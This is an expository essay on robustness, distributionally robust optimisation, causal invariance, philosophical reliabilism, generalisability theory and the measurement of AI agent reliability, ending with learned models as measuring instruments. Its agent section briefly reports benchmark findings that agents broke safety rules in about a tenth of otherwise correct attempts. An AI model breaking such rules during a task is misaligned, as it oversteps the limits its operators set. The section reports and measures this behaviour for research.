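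Rothenhäusler and Bühlmann (2022), in *Distributionally robust and generalizable inference*, contrast distributionally robust optimisation with robust statistics by how each weights outliers. Robust statistics gives an outlier such as the mistyped 800 less than its share of the weight, whereas distributionally robust optimisation gives it more, since future data may contain more cases like it.

### A confidence interval as a worst case

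The best evidence that the two problems belong together is that a familiar confidence limit turns out to be a worst case. Duchi and Namkoong (2016), in *Variance-based regularization with convex objectives*, consider all ways of reweighting the $n$ observed cases. Case $i$ has weight $p_i$ instead of $1/n$, and the weights must satisfy

$$\frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n}\tfrac{1}{2}(np_i-1)^2 \le \frac{\rho}{n}.$$

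The left-hand side is the chi-square divergence from equal weights, so the set is a ball of radius $\rho/n$ around the data. The average loss rises fastest when each weight changes in proportion to how far that case's loss lies above or below the mean. If $\bar\ell$ is the mean loss and $s^2$ its variance in the sample, the worst case is

$$\bar\ell + \sqrt{\frac{2\rho s^2}{n}},$$

provided that this leaves no weight negative.

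Suppose a model makes 20 errors in 100 test cases. The mean loss is 0.20 and the variance is 0.2 × 0.8 = 0.16. With $\rho = 1.92$, each error's weight rises from 0.0100 to about 0.0139 and each correct answer's weight falls to about 0.0090. The weighted error rate is then $0.20 + \sqrt{2 \times 1.92 \times 0.16/100}$, or about 0.278. The usual upper limit of a 95% confidence interval, 0.20 + 1.96 × 0.04, is also about 0.278, because 2 × 1.92 is about the square of 1.96.

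Duchi, Glynn and Namkoong (2016), in *Statistics of Robust Optimization*, prove that for a broad family of divergences, the coverage of the interval from the best case to the worst approaches the intended level as the sample grows. When someone has used the same data to choose among decisions, the same guarantee holds for the lowest achievable expected loss, if only one decision achieves it.

The new interval can improve on the textbook one. With 2 errors in 100, the textbook lower limit is −0.007, an impossible error rate, while the best reweighting gives 0. But with no errors, the worst reweighting also gives 0, because there are no errors to weight more heavily. The reweightings in the ball can't include kinds of cases that the sample lacks, so the ball usually doesn't contain the true population. The coverage result requires only that some reweighting in the ball match the population's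 expected loss.

In training, the extra term penalises models whose losses vary a lot. Suppose model A has a mean loss of 0.20 with variance 0.16, and model B has a mean loss of 0.22 with variance 0.01. With 100 cases and $\rho = 1.92$, their worst-case losses are 0.278 and 0.240, so the method picks B. With 10,000 cases they are 0.208 and 0.222, so it picks A. If the loss only records right or wrong, however, the mean determines the variance, and the model with fewer errors always has the lower worst-case loss. Hu and colleagues showed in 2018 that reweighting of this kind selects the same classifier as ordinary training in that case. With graded losses, Duchi and Namkoong found better performance on rare classes and slightly worse performance on common ones. They also prove that the method is somewhat less efficient in classical problems where ordinary estimation is already optimal.

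### When the population changes

A radius of $\rho/n$ shrinks as data accumulate, as it should for sampling error. But more patients from the home hospital do not make the third hospital more similar to it, so protection against a changed population needs a radius $r$ that does not depend on $n$. The worst case for the 20% error rate is then $0.20 + \sqrt{2r \times 0.16}$. With $r = 0.0192$, this is 0.278 for both 100 and 10,000 cases, whereas the sampling limit falls from 0.278 to 0.208.

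Rothenhäusler and Bühlmann combine the two in a single interval. For normal data with variance 1, and any target population within a Kullback–Leibler divergence $r$ of the one sampled (another measure of how far apart two distributions are), they use

$$\bar{x} \pm \left(\frac{1.96}{\sqrt{n}} + \sqrt{2r}\right).$$

With $r = 0.02$, the half-width is 0.396 for 100 observations, and no amount of data brings it below 0.2.

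The pneumonia model's error rate was 0.10 at its home hospital and 0.21 at the third hospital. The smallest chi-square ball whose worst case reaches 0.21 has a radius of about 0.067, which is the radius one would use for sampling error after testing only 29 patients. A developer who used this ball would have to claim no more precision with 10,000 test cases than with 29.

Even this ball protects only against a different mix of familiar cases. If the third hospital's scanner produces images unlike any at home, no reweighting of the home images will match them. A Wasserstein ball can include them, because Wasserstein distance measures how far the data must move to turn one distribution into the other. But Duchi and colleagues note that the radii known to guarantee that the ball contains the true distribution shrink only at the rate $n^{-1/d}$, for $n$ samples of $d$-dimensional data. With ten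 dimensions, halving the radius takes 1,024 times as much data, whereas halving the width of an ordinary confidence interval takes four times as much.

### Three choices behind robust training

Hanselle, Margraf and colleagues (2026), in *Unification and Optimization of Robust Supervised Learning*, extend the scheme to methods whose inventors had not described them in terms of sets of distributions. They describe Freiesleben and Grote's account as a conceptual analysis without an algorithm, and aim to supply one. In their framework, a method is defined by a reference distribution, a set of distributions around it (the ambiguity set), and a disambiguation principle, which determines whether to train for the worst distribution in the set, the best, or something in between.

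| Method | Reference distribution | Ambiguity set | Principle |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary training | Observed data | Reference only | None needed |
| Mixup | Blends of pairs of examples | Reference only | None needed |
| Label smoothing | Observed data with less certain labels | Reference only | None needed |
| Distributionally robust optimisation | Observed data | Ball around the data | Worst case |
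| Distributionally favourable optimisation | Observed data | Ball around the data | Best case |

Planning for the best case suits training data with correctable errors, where some nearby distribution is cleaner than the observed one.

The framework also shows when two methods duplicate each other. In linear regression with squared loss, adding Gaussian noise to the inputs has the same effect as penalising large coefficients, and Mixup leaves the solution unchanged, so combining the two achieves nothing that more noise would not. Combining label smoothing with noise, however, does give new solutions. Hanselle and colleagues prove that Mixup can stop being redundant with another loss or a non-linear model, so these results don't carry over to neural networks.

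In their experiments on networks, they trained an image classifier on clean photographs and tested it on 19 kinds of corruption, such as noise and blur. Ordinary training gave an error of 25.1%. Wasserstein training cut this to 19.5% when they tuned it on clean images, and to 16.7% when they tuned it on kinds of corruption not in the test. The best combination, also tuned on those other kinds of corruption, reached 14.8%. A method that only reweights examples did no better than ordinary training (25.3%), perhaps because reweighting sharp photographs cannot produce a blurred one.

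A second task was to predict which of two chatbot replies people prefer, with training on helpfulness data and testing on harmlessness data. Adding noise to the inputs was the most accurate single method, cutting the error from 49.0% to about 39%. A combination of methods reached 32.1%, but only when Hanselle and colleagues tuned it on some of the harmlessness data.

They conclude that there is "no single best coalition" of methods. The best choice changed with the corruption, and often with whether they scored errors or calibration. They could not reliably identify it from clean data. When they used clean images to choose both the method and its settings, the chosen method had an error of 24.4%, while Wasserstein training would have had 19.5%. The framework lists the options, but choosing well among them required data resembling the shift.

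### Random changes instead of the worst ones

Many shifts have no tendency to be the worst possible. A survey team reaches slightly too many retired people, or one batch of samples sits too long in a warm room. Jeong and Rothenhäusler (2022), in *Calibrated inference*, model such accidents as random changes that raise the probability of some kinds of case and lower that of others. If the changes are symmetric, in the sense that they treat equally probable events alike, the variance of every sample average grows by the same factor:

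$$\mathrm{Var}\Big(\frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^n \psi(D_i)\Big) = \frac{\delta^2}{n}\,\mathrm{Var}(\psi(D)).$$

Here $\psi$ is any quantity computed from a case $D$, and $\delta = 1$ means there is only sampling error. The usual standard error can't reveal $\delta$, because the spread within the dataset is almost the same whether or not its distribution has shifted.

Jeong and Rothenhäusler find $\delta$ by comparing several estimates of the same quantity, for example from regressions with different control variables. If the estimates disagree by more than sampling error would explain, the excess indicates the size of the random shift. For $K$ estimates with uncorrelated errors, the interval is

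$$\hat\theta \pm t_{K-1}\,\frac{\hat\sigma_{\text{bet}}}{\sqrt{K-1}},$$

where $\hat\theta$ is their precision-weighted average, $\hat\sigma^2_{\text{bet}}$ is their weighted mean squared distance from it, and $t_{K-1}$ comes from the t distribution. Suppose five estimates of an effect are 2, 4, 5, 6 and 8, each with an ordinary standard error of 1. Sampling error alone would give 5 ± 0.9. But the estimates have a variance of 5 where sampling predicts 1, so $\delta$ is about 2.2. The new interval is 5 ± 2.8, partly because five estimates are few from which to judge $\delta$.

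This turns the stability checks Yu recommends into a number, but it needs strong assumptions. All the estimates must be of the same quantity, which only knowledge of the subject can establish. In simulations, leaving an important control variable out of one of eight regressions inflated $\delta$ and made the intervals too wide. Intervals can also be too narrow, which is more dangerous, because real shifts may affect parts of the distribution unequally and an error that moves all the estimates together doesn't make them disagree. The theory also assumes that the random shift shrinks at the same rate as sampling error. Jeong and Rothenhäusler believe the method is useful for shifts of constant size, but they don't prove it.

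When their assumptions hold, the new intervals can have much better coverage than ordinary ones. In the simulation with 1,000 cases and the strongest perturbation, $\delta$ is about 3.3, so an ordinary 95% interval should cover the truth only about 45% of the time. The new intervals covered it much more often. The test on real data used the grades of 649 Portuguese students. They ranked seven factors by importance on random halves of the data, and the halves agreed on the top factor in about 24% of trials, against 9% for an analyst who picked one regression at random. Random halves come from the same population, so this is evidence of stability under resampling but not under shifts.

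### Changes that leave the causes alone

Bühlmann (2018), in *Invariance, Causality and Robustness*, uses causal relations to determine which distributions belong in the set. Suppose data come from several environments, such as clinics. The environments may change the predictors by any amount, but they don't act directly on the outcome or alter how its causes produce it. Bühlmann shows that, in a linear model, the coefficients with the smallest worst-case squared error over all such environments are the causal ones.

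Let the severity of a disease be $Y = X + \varepsilon$, where $X$ is a patient's exposure to its cause. Clinics also record a symptom score $W = Y + \eta + A$, where $A$ is a clinic's habit of scoring high or low. All the random terms are independent with mean 0 and variance 1. The relation between exposure and severity is invariant, meaning that it is the same in every clinic, but the relation between score and severity is not. If we predict severity by $(1-w)X + wW$, the expected squared error is

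$$(1-w)^2 + w^2 + \gamma w^2,$$

where $\gamma$ is how many times larger the variance of clinics' habits is in use than in training.

| Weight on the symptom score | As in training ($\gamma = 1$) | $\gamma = 4$ | $\gamma = 25$ |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1/3 (least squares) | 0.67 | 1.00 | 3.33 |
| 1/6 | 0.75 | 0.83 | 1.42 |
| 0 (cause only) | 1.00 | 1.00 | 1.00 |

Each rule has the lowest error in one column. The causal rule's error is the same everywhere, but in familiar clinics it is 50% higher than the error of least squares.

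Anchor regression, which Bühlmann describes, finds the intermediate rules from data. It splits each prediction error into a part predictable from the environment and a remainder, and multiplies the square of the first part by $\gamma$. Rothenhäusler and colleagues proved that this penalised error equals the worst-case error over shifts up to $\gamma$ times as strong as the observed ones, in the same directions. The result holds even when environments affect the outcome directly, but large values of $\gamma$ may then fail to recover the causal coefficients.

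One can also infer causes from invariance. Peters and colleagues test which sets of predictors have the same relation to the outcome in every observed environment, and keep only the predictors that all these sets share. In yeast data on 6,170 genes, with 1,479 measurements from gene deletions, the method yielded only eight proposed effects of one gene on another, six of which were correct.

The protection also depends on the model. In one of Bühlmann's simulations with strong shifts, a non-linear version of anchor regression reduced the median error by 83% when the underlying model had a linear part. The same correction doubled the error when the underlying model was a random forest (an average of many decision trees) with no linear part.

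### How large a set, and what shape?

The main objection to the approach is that the data do not determine the set's size or shape. Theory supplies the 1.92 for sampling error, but a single dataset contains no comparable information about a future shift, and the worst case may be of little use. Rothenhäusler and Bühlmann concede that any finding breaks down under arbitrary shifts, and often under very small ones.

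They reply by asking instead how large a shift would reverse the sign of a result. For a normal distribution with mean 0.2 and variance 1, the answer is a Kullback–Leibler divergence of 0.2²/2, or 0.02. With 10,000 observations, the mean is 20 standard errors from zero, but a shift of 0.02 is enough to reduce it to zero. To judge whether 0.02 is small, one can compare it with the divergences between real datasets, as researchers have done for national surveys. One can also allow only some features of the data to change, such as the ages of the people studied, to find out which changes threaten the result.

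Others choose the radius by trial. In the simulations of *Calibrating Ambiguity Set via Diagnostic Transport for Distributionally Robust Optimization* (2026), the search enlarges the radius until the worst-case bound holds often enough on a fixed set of trial batches. If necessary, it continues until the ambiguity set contains every possible distribution, and the stock buyer then orders the maximum. *A Unified Perspective on Conformal Prediction and Wasserstein Distributionally Robust Optimization* (2026) notes that even radii meant only for sampling error can depend on unknown constants and be overly conservative. It allows the user to treat the radius as a design choice, but the worst case is then no longer a confidence limit.

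The shape of an uncertainty set is harder to choose than its size. *Robustness Measures in Distributionally Robust Optimization* (2025) gives an example in which the robust solution for one kind of set is less robust than the ordinary solution when robustness is measured using another kind. A developer who picks the wrong shape may therefore do worse than one who uses the ordinary solution.

Bühlmann takes the shape from differences already observed between environments, which leaves only the strength $\gamma$ to choose. One can set it by leaving out whole environments and predicting them from the rest. This seems the best of the replies, because it uses evidence about shifts that have happened. But it needs data from several environments, and it only enlarges the differences found there. If every clinic in the training data used the same scanner, no value of $\gamma$ protects the model against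 a new one.

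## Reliability as the wider notion

A hospital that buys the pneumonia model wants correct diagnoses, and cares about stability and robustness mainly because they affect how many diagnoses will be correct. This suggests another way to relate the four properties, with reliability as the aim and the other three as parts of it or evidence for it.

In process reliabilism, a philosophical theory Alvin Goldman proposed in 1979, a belief is justified if it comes from a process with a high probability of producing true beliefs. Reading a road sign in daylight is such a process, unlike guessing. When someone believes whatever a model outputs, the process is as reliable as the model is accurate. A small generalisation gap is then useful evidence of reliability, because it makes accuracy on the training data a fair guide to accuracy on new patients. Robustness matters because it keeps accuracy high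 when conditions change.

To apply the theory, we must decide which cases to count. A doctor at the third hospital could say that her belief comes from trusting the pneumonia model, which is correct in about 86% of cases on average across the four hospitals, or from trusting the model at her hospital, where it is correct in 79%. Both descriptions are true. Philosophers call this the generality problem, and it resembles the choice of domain in Freiesleben and Grote's definition of robustness.

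### Threats from development to use

Grote and colleagues organise their survey around threats to reliability, grouped by when they arise. During development, the main threat is that no accepted theory explains why deep networks generalise. During deployment, the environment may change, sometimes because of the model itself, as when a forecast of infections prompts a lockdown that prevents the predicted infections. The model may also have learned a shortcut, like the classifier that used snow in the background to distinguish wolves from huskies.

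Other threats arise when people fit a model into their work. A doctor usually has other evidence and an opinion of her own. If she overrules the model whenever they disagree, it cannot make her diagnoses more accurate, however good it is. Grote and colleagues would ideally want randomised trials to test whether a model makes clinicians' decisions more reliable, although these trials raise problems that drug trials do not.

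This arrangement is a good reason to treat reliability as the wider notion. Its failures of reliability include poor generalisation and poor robustness, as well as failures that no test of the fitted model would reveal.

### Usually right, but easily wrong

If a disease affects 2% of patients, a model that always answers "healthy" is right 98% of the time. By Goldman's standard, a doctor who believes the model's answers is justified, even though those answers don't depend on the patient. Vandenburgh (2023), in *Machine Learning and Knowledge*, argues from cases like this that a high share of correct outputs is not enough for trust.

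On this account, trusting a model means treating its output as sufficient for belief, without further inquiry. Many philosophers hold that we should believe, and act on, only what we know. Knowledge requires more than a justified true belief. Someone who reads 8:14 from a stopped clock at 8:14 has a justified true belief about the time but doesn't know it. Similarly, if the Blue Bus company runs 80% of a city's buses, a court that blamed it for every bus crash would usually be right but wouldn't know who caused any particular crash.

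These beliefs lack safety. A belief is safe if it could not easily have been false, that is, if it is true in all similar circumstances in which the person would still hold it. Had the person looked at the clock a minute later, it would still have shown 8:14 and they would have been wrong, so the belief about the time is unsafe.

Vandenburgh applies the condition to a COVID-19 detector whose developers took their positive and negative X-rays from different collections. Images from the two collections differed in how much space they showed above the patient's shoulders, and the model learned to use this difference. A correct diagnosis that depends on this difference is unsafe, because a healthy patient in the same position could have had the same result. DeGrave and colleagues tested for this by combining healthy lungs with backgrounds from COVID-19 images, and the model did worse on the combined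 images.

A model can be safe without ignoring every irrelevant feature. Suppose a model has two yes-or-no inputs, $x$ and $y$, each coded as 1 or 0, and has to report $x$. It computes $z = x + 0.3xy$ and answers "yes" if $z$ exceeds 0.5. The irrelevant input $y$ can change $z$, but it never changes the answer, which is always correct, so the model is safe.

Reliability also depends on where people use the model. If a detector can't tell COVID-19 from SARS, a correct positive result may be safe where SARS is very rare. Where SARS is common, even correct positive results are unsafe, because the patient could easily have had SARS instead. For the same reason, Vandenburgh does not require a model to resist every possible attacker. If attacks are likely, a hospital can make the model harder to fool or keep attackers out of its systems.

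It is hard to say what could "easily" have happened. Vandenburgh suggests counting an alternative as close when its probability, given the model's output, exceeds some threshold. If 20% of a detector's positive results are actually SARS cases, it fails the test at a threshold of 5%. But suppose the errors come from 20 rare infections, each responsible for 1% of the positive results. No single infection exceeds the threshold, so the correct results count as safe, even though 20% of the positive results are wrong. They become unsafe again if we treat "some other infection" as one alternative, but a doctor would still want to know the error rate.

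Stefan Buijsman's local version of reliabilism, which Grote and colleagues describe, is closer to Goldman's. An output need only be reliable over a limited range of circumstances similar to the actual ones, as long as the range is wide enough to rule out an accidental match between input and output. Suppose half the scans at the third hospital are clear and half are blurred, and the model is right on 97% of the clear ones and 61% of the blurred ones. Its overall accuracy there is 79%, but a doctor could be justified in believing its result for a clear scan. The model that always answers "healthy" would no longer count as reliable everywhere, because it does badly on patients whose scans resemble those of sick people.

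This reduces the generality problem without removing it, because someone still has to choose the range. If the range is a single scan, a model that always gives the same answer to that scan is either 100% or 0% reliable, depending on whether the answer is true. If the range includes every patient, reliability is the same as overall accuracy. Measuring similarity is also hard. As Vandenburgh notes, moving a patient a few centimetres can change most of the pixels in an X-ray, though the circumstances are almost the same. A hacker could also replace a healthy patient's image with an exact copy of a sick patient's, so that the two cases have identical data but very different circumstances.

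### Computational reliabilism

A hospital that understands safety and local reliability still needs a way to recognise a reliable model. One common way is to inspect how the model computes its outputs, which is often impossible with large networks. *Beyond Transparency* (Durán, 2026) proposes relying on evidence from outside the model's workings. In this theory, computational reliabilism, a person is justified in believing an output if and only if it was produced by a reliable algorithmic system, meaning one that gives true or scientifically valid outputs most of the time. "Most of the time" refers to the system's tendency over an appropriate range of cases, which may differ from its record so far.

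Since nobody can observe such a tendency directly, Durán looks for three types of indicator. Technical indicators include accuracy, tolerance of changes of domain, and validation against independent data. Scientific indicators concern whether the developers used relevant expertise and connected the system to established theory. Social indicators concern how the wider community receives the outputs, such as whether others can replicate them and how disputes about them turn out.

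One of Durán's examples is BenevolentAI, a system that searched biomedical data and proposed baricitinib, an arthritis drug, as a treatment for COVID-19. It used a proven search method and drew on existing knowledge of genes and drugs. Other scientists then warned that baricitinib could weaken the body's defences against viruses, which is especially dangerous for people with immune deficiencies. The team behind the proposal accepted limits on when the system's output was reliable, and further laboratory tests supported the team's belief in the drug. The technical and scientific indicators were good from the start, but a public dispute was needed to establish which patients the recommendation suited.

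On this view, generalisation and robustness are evidence of reliability but do not establish it by themselves. In 2016, Wu and Zhang trained a network on more than 1,850 identity photographs to tell criminals from other people. Its area under the ROC curve was 0.954, which means a criminal's photograph scored higher than another person's about 95% of the time. When they retrained the network on random labels, its accuracy fell to 48%, so they concluded that the original result did not come from overfitting. Durán still considers the network unreliable because its two categories had no connection with any research on crime.

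This verdict is right, but it doesn't follow easily from the definition. If the network did label most people correctly over an appropriate range of cases, it would meet the definition whatever criminologists thought of it. If it would fail on a more varied set of photographs, as Durán suspects it might, it lacks ordinary robustness. Its lack of grounding in theory is best understood as evidence of that. Since there is no good reason to expect faces to reveal convictions, the network had probably found a shortcut, such as a difference in how the two groups were photographed. But Durán treats scientific grounding as necessary for reliability, not just as a sign that the outputs are likely to be true.

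Grote and colleagues raise a deeper objection to an earlier version of computational reliabilism. Two of its safeguards were a history of successful use and the judgement of experts. Both depend on a field having settled standards, which machine learning often unsettles. For example, lawyers and philosophers disagree about how much weight judges should give to an algorithm's estimate of a defendant's risk. The theory may therefore presuppose the understanding of models' standing that it is supposed to provide.

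The 2026 version meets part of this objection by counting disputes among the indicators. A dispute can improve a system when the people involved agree on what would settle it, as they did when they tested baricitinib in the laboratory. Courts have no such test, because nobody can observe whether a defendant who stayed in prison would have reoffended if released. Medicine has similar problems. When hospitals in South Korea and Denmark tried IBM's Watson for Oncology, only a fraction of its outputs matched the best diagnoses of local doctors. Durán concludes that a system may be reliable only locally, but someone still has to decide whether the local doctors are the right standard. The chapter also leaves open how to rank or weigh the indicators when they conflict.

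### Reliability as generalisation to other conditions

Psychologists have a theory that quantifies some of these choices. They had long measured the reliability of a test by how well repeated measurements agree. In the 1960s and early 1970s, Lee Cronbach and colleagues pointed out that this agreement depends on what changes between measurements, such as the rater, the day or the questions. In their generalisability theory, a score is a sample from all the scores that the user would accept as equally good measurements. Reliability is how well one can generalise from the observed conditions to all acceptable ones.

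Suppose several raters mark an essay by each person. The mark that rater $r$ gives person $p$ is

$$X_{pr} = \mu + a_p + b_r + e_{pr}.$$

Here $\mu$ is the overall mean and $a_p$ is how far the person's average over all acceptable raters lies from it. The rater's general leniency is $b_r$, and $e_{pr}$ is everything else, including a rater's particular liking for one person's style. If the same $n$ raters mark everyone, the coefficient for ranking people is

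$$\frac{\sigma_p^2}{\sigma_p^2 + \sigma_{pr}^2/n},$$

where $\sigma_p^2$ is the variance between persons and $\sigma_{pr}^2$ is the variance of $e_{pr}$, called the person-by-rater variance. If these are 4 and 2, the coefficient is 4/6, or 0.67, with one rater and 4/4.5, or 0.89, with four.

Leniency does not appear in the formula because a strict rater lowers everyone's mark equally, leaving the ranking unchanged. But it matters if candidates must reach a fixed pass mark. Leniency then counts as error, and if its variance is 1, the coefficient falls to 0.57 with one rater and 0.84 with four. The same marks are therefore more reliable for choosing the best candidate than for deciding who passes.

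This makes reliability a kind of generalisation. Learning theorists generalise from training cases to a fitted model's performance on new cases, whereas Cronbach and colleagues generalise from some measurements of a person to others. Both need the sample to represent the target. If all the raters come from one school, we can't use the coefficient to predict how raters from other schools would mark.

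The coefficient also depends on who takes the test. If the variance between persons is 1 instead of 4, the coefficient with one rater falls from 0.67 to 0.33, even though the raters are just as careful. A test that gives everyone the same mark is stable, but this doesn't raise its coefficient, because the variance between persons is zero. A bias that all the raters share can raise the coefficient. If they all prefer long essays, people who write long essays get consistently higher marks, and this counts as a real difference between persons.

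The same method can be applied to language models, with models in place of persons and with tasks and repeated runs in place of raters. Suppose that the variance in success between models is 0.02, that the variance from some models being better at some tasks is 0.10, and that run-to-run variance is 0.08. If each model tries 26 tasks five times, the coefficient for ranking the models is

$$\frac{0.02}{0.02 + 0.10/26 + 0.08/130} \approx 0.82.$$

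Running each model once on 130 tasks instead gives a coefficient of about 0.94 for the same number of runs. New tasks are more useful than repetitions for ranking models. But without repetitions, an evaluator can't tell how much a model varies from one run to the next, and that variation may be what its users care about most.

### Dividing the reliability of AI agents

An AI agent is a system, usually built around a language model, that uses software tools to carry out tasks such as changing a flight booking. In *Towards a Science of AI Agent Reliability*, Rabanser, Kapoor and colleagues (2026) divide an agent's reliability into four dimensions and propose twelve metrics for them. They chose the dimensions by looking for concerns that recur in aviation, nuclear power and other industries where failures are dangerous.

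| Dimension | What the metrics cover |
|---|---|
| Consistency | Whether repeated runs agree in their success or failure, the types of action taken, the order of the actions and the resources used |
| Robustness | The share of the original accuracy that remains after tool faults, changes in data formats or rewording of the request |
| Predictability | Calibration, whether successes get higher confidence than failures, and the Brier score, which reflects both |
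| Safety | How often the agent breaks a rule, and how severe the violations are |

To measure the consistency of outcomes, Rabanser and colleagues run each task several times. If the agent succeeds in a share $\hat p_t$ of the runs on task $t$, its score for that task is

$$(2\hat p_t - 1)^2,$$

and the overall score is the average over tasks. Five successes out of five give a score of 1, and so do five failures. Three successes out of five give 0.04. An agent that always succeeds on 60% of tasks and always fails on the rest therefore scores 1, while an agent that succeeds in three runs out of five on every task scores 0.04, although both are 60% accurate.

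Two metrics compare the actions themselves, one by their mix and the other by their order. If an agent searches, reads and then writes in one run, but reads, searches and then writes in another, the mix is identical and scores 1. The order scores 0.33, because turning one sequence into the other takes two edits in a sequence of three actions.

Rabanser and colleagues tested 15 models from OpenAI, Google and Anthropic, released between early 2024 and mid-2026. They used 165 tasks from GAIA, a test of general assistance that involves web browsing and files, and 26 airline tasks from τ-bench, a simulation of customer service. They excluded the other 24 airline tasks because an earlier check had found errors in them. Each agent attempted every task five times. The team also tried five rewordings of each task and injected tool faults with a probability of 20%.

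Overall reliability improved only slightly over 24 months of releases, while accuracy rose steadily. The reliability gains were moderate on τ-bench and barely visible on GAIA. Agents often failed when they repeated a task they had already solved, and they varied more in the order of their actions than in the types of action they chose. Most coped well with tool faults and format changes, but several did much worse when the request was reworded. Smaller models were often at least as consistent as larger ones. Recent models were better calibrated and had fewer violations. Agents' ability to identify which tasks they would fail improved on τ-bench but not on GAIA.

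Newer models still have trouble with consistency. UA.News' *AI agents failed more than a third of everyday task attempts*, which retells a TechCrunch report, describes ShellBench, a benchmark that ran each task three times under identical conditions. OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra scored highest but succeeded in all three runs on fewer than half the tasks. Across all models, about 10% of attempts that gave a broadly correct result still broke at least one safety requirement. Counting only correct outputs would miss these violations.

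ShellBench also shows a limitation of the Princeton experiments, which used only one software set-up for each benchmark. Meta's Muse Wonder Full scored 56% in one set-up and 38.1% in another, so a reliability score describes the model and its software together. Rabanser and colleagues also acknowledge that the language model they used to judge safety violations may itself be unreliable. They turned off deliberate randomness where they could, which may have made the agents look more consistent than they would be in ordinary use.

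The metrics are only partly independent of accuracy, although Rabanser and colleagues describe them as independent. Their formula for outcome consistency implies that an agent with an average success rate of $a$ has an average score of at least $(2a-1)^2$. At 50% accuracy the score can be anywhere from 0 to 1, but at 90% it is at least 0.64. They accept that a perfectly accurate agent would automatically be consistent, and reply that current agents are far from perfect. But accuracy starts to force consistency up well before an agent is perfect.

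### Is the bundle a framework or a checklist?

The four dimensions work well as shared definitions, because two companies that report an agent's outcome consistency on the same tasks are reporting the same thing. But the scheme contains almost no implications between its parts, and the experiments suggest that developers shouldn't expect many, since calibration improved while consistency barely did.

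For now the bundle is a checklist with good measurements, and the list could also have been different. Several industries sharing a concern is a good reason to include it, but doesn't show that the list is complete. The web page for Princeton University's *HAL Reliability Evaluation*, a public dashboard of these results, already adds abstention to the other four. Rabanser and colleagues acknowledge this by calling their scheme a "working operationalization". They argue that the classical engineering definition, which resembles NIST's but is stated as a probability, doesn't yet suit agents, because nobody has settled what counts as a failure or which tasks and conditions an agent will meet.

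A checklist can still be useful, but an overall score needs weights. Rabanser and colleagues take the plain average of consistency, robustness and predictability. An agent that scores 0.9, 0.9 and 0.3 on these, in that order, gets 0.7 overall, the same as an agent that scores 0.7 on all three. But the first agent's statements of confidence are nearly worthless, which would matter a great deal to a company that uses them to decide which refunds a person should check.

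They leave safety out of the average because good scores elsewhere could hide a rare disaster. Their safety score, which is 1 minus the frequency of violations times their average severity, has a similar problem. An agent that commits a violation of the highest severity, 1, in 1% of tasks scores 0.99, the same as an agent that commits a violation of the lowest severity, 0.25, in 4% of tasks. They also publish frequency and severity separately, which distinguishes the two agents. A company could also set a minimum for each dimension, so that a high score on one can't make up for a low score on another.

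The weight each dimension of reliability should get also depends on the agent's purpose. An agent that handles refunds should be consistent, but consistency is a fault in one meant to suggest new ideas. Rabanser and colleagues therefore let users reweight or drop dimensions, so an agent's degree of reliability depends on what it is used for.

Goldman's theory suggests a less arbitrary way to set some of the weights, based on how much each property changes the share of correct outputs in actual use. Suppose an agent is right 80% of the time normally and 40% of the time when a tool fails. If tools fail in 2% of sessions, its overall accuracy is 79.2%. If they fail in 30% of sessions, it is 68%. Robustness to faults scores 0.5 in both cases but matters much more in the second. The weight depends on how often tools fail, which a company can measure for its own tools even if nobody can list every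 request its agent will receive.

But this method does not account for consistency. An agent that always succeeds on the same 60% of tasks produces the same share of correct outputs as one that succeeds in three out of five runs on every task. A company can learn which tasks the first agent fails and give them to its staff. The second agent may fail on any task, so two customers with identical claims may get different answers.

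## The case for keeping the properties apart

A single agent can give different answers to two customers with identical claims. Two fitted models can also give different answers from each other, even if they come from the same training procedure and have passed the same tests. Žliobaitė (2026) argues in *What Do Learned Models Measure?* that this difference between models is a distinct failure, which tests of generalisation, calibration and robustness do not rule out. If she is right, a framework that treats these properties as variations on one idea could lead people to think they have checked for a failure when they haven't.

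Her argument is about models that people use as measuring instruments. Scientists once relied on instruments with a fixed physical design, but they increasingly use learned models to infer quantities from data. She discusses this change in a companion paper, *AI in Science* (2026).

### Learned instruments

The maker of an ordinary thermometer chooses a physical effect, such as the expansion of a liquid, and works out how it corresponds to temperature. In a learned thermometer, training produces the correspondence. Žliobaitė defines a learned measurement function as a mapping

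$$m_\theta : X \times \mathcal{C}_z \to \mathbb{R},$$

which takes an observation from $X$ and a context from $\mathcal{C}_z$ and returns a number that people interpret as the value of a quantity $z$. The parameters $\theta$ are learned, and $\mathcal{C}_z$ contains the contexts in which the quantity keeps its meaning. Nobody writes the mapping down. It depends on the training data, the class of models, the loss function and the optimisation method, and several different mappings may fit the data equally well.

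A liquid thermometer and an infrared one work differently, but both count as measuring temperature because their readings agree, apart from differences in calibration and noise. Žliobaitė applies this standard to learned models. An admissible realisation is any version of the procedure that people would accept as a legitimate way to measure the same quantity, such as a model retrained on a new sample or one that uses different sensors. A model that reports the temperature of a wall instead of the air is not admissible, because it measures something else.

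Let $\mathcal{M}_z$ be the set of all measurement functions that come from admissible realisations. The measurement of $z$ is stable if

$$m_1(\phi_{m_1}(o), c) \approx m_2(\phi_{m_2}(o), c) \quad \text{for all } m_1, m_2 \in \mathcal{M}_z,\ \text{all } o \text{ and all } c.$$

Here $o$ is the underlying observation, and $\phi_m$ extracts from it the inputs that model $m$ uses, so the two models can have different sensors. The sign $\approx$ allows for a change of scale, so a reading in Celsius can agree with one in Fahrenheit. The definition sets no threshold for how close two readings must be, which matters because networks trained from different starting points almost never agree exactly.

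Suppose two learned thermometers give these readings in degrees Celsius on three days.

| True temperature | Device A | Device B |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 9 | 11 |
| 20 | 21 | 19 |
| 30 | 29 | 31 |

Each device is wrong by exactly 1 degree every day, so they are equally accurate, and an interval of 1 degree either side of the reading always contains the true temperature. But device A's readings rise by 12 degrees between the first two days and by 8 between the last two, while device B's rise by 8 and then by 12. Someone studying when the air warmed faster would reach opposite conclusions with the two devices, and no conversion of scale would make them agree.

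### One model or all of them

Now suppose that humid air doesn't affect either device's readings. Both are then robust to humidity, but they still disagree. Žliobaitė explains this by what each property compares. In her notation, robustness requires

$$m(x) \approx m(x+\delta) \quad \text{for all } m \text{ and all } \delta \in \Delta,$$

where $\Delta$ is the set of permitted changes to the inputs, data or environment. Although the formula covers every model, it compares each one only with itself. Measurement stability holds the quantity and the observation fixed and compares the models with one another. To test device A for robustness, we would take it into humid air. To test for measurement stability, we need device B.

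Generalisation is insufficient for a simpler reason. It limits a model's expected error but doesn't determine which of several equally accurate models training will produce, and the table shows how much such models can differ. Two well-calibrated models can also disagree.

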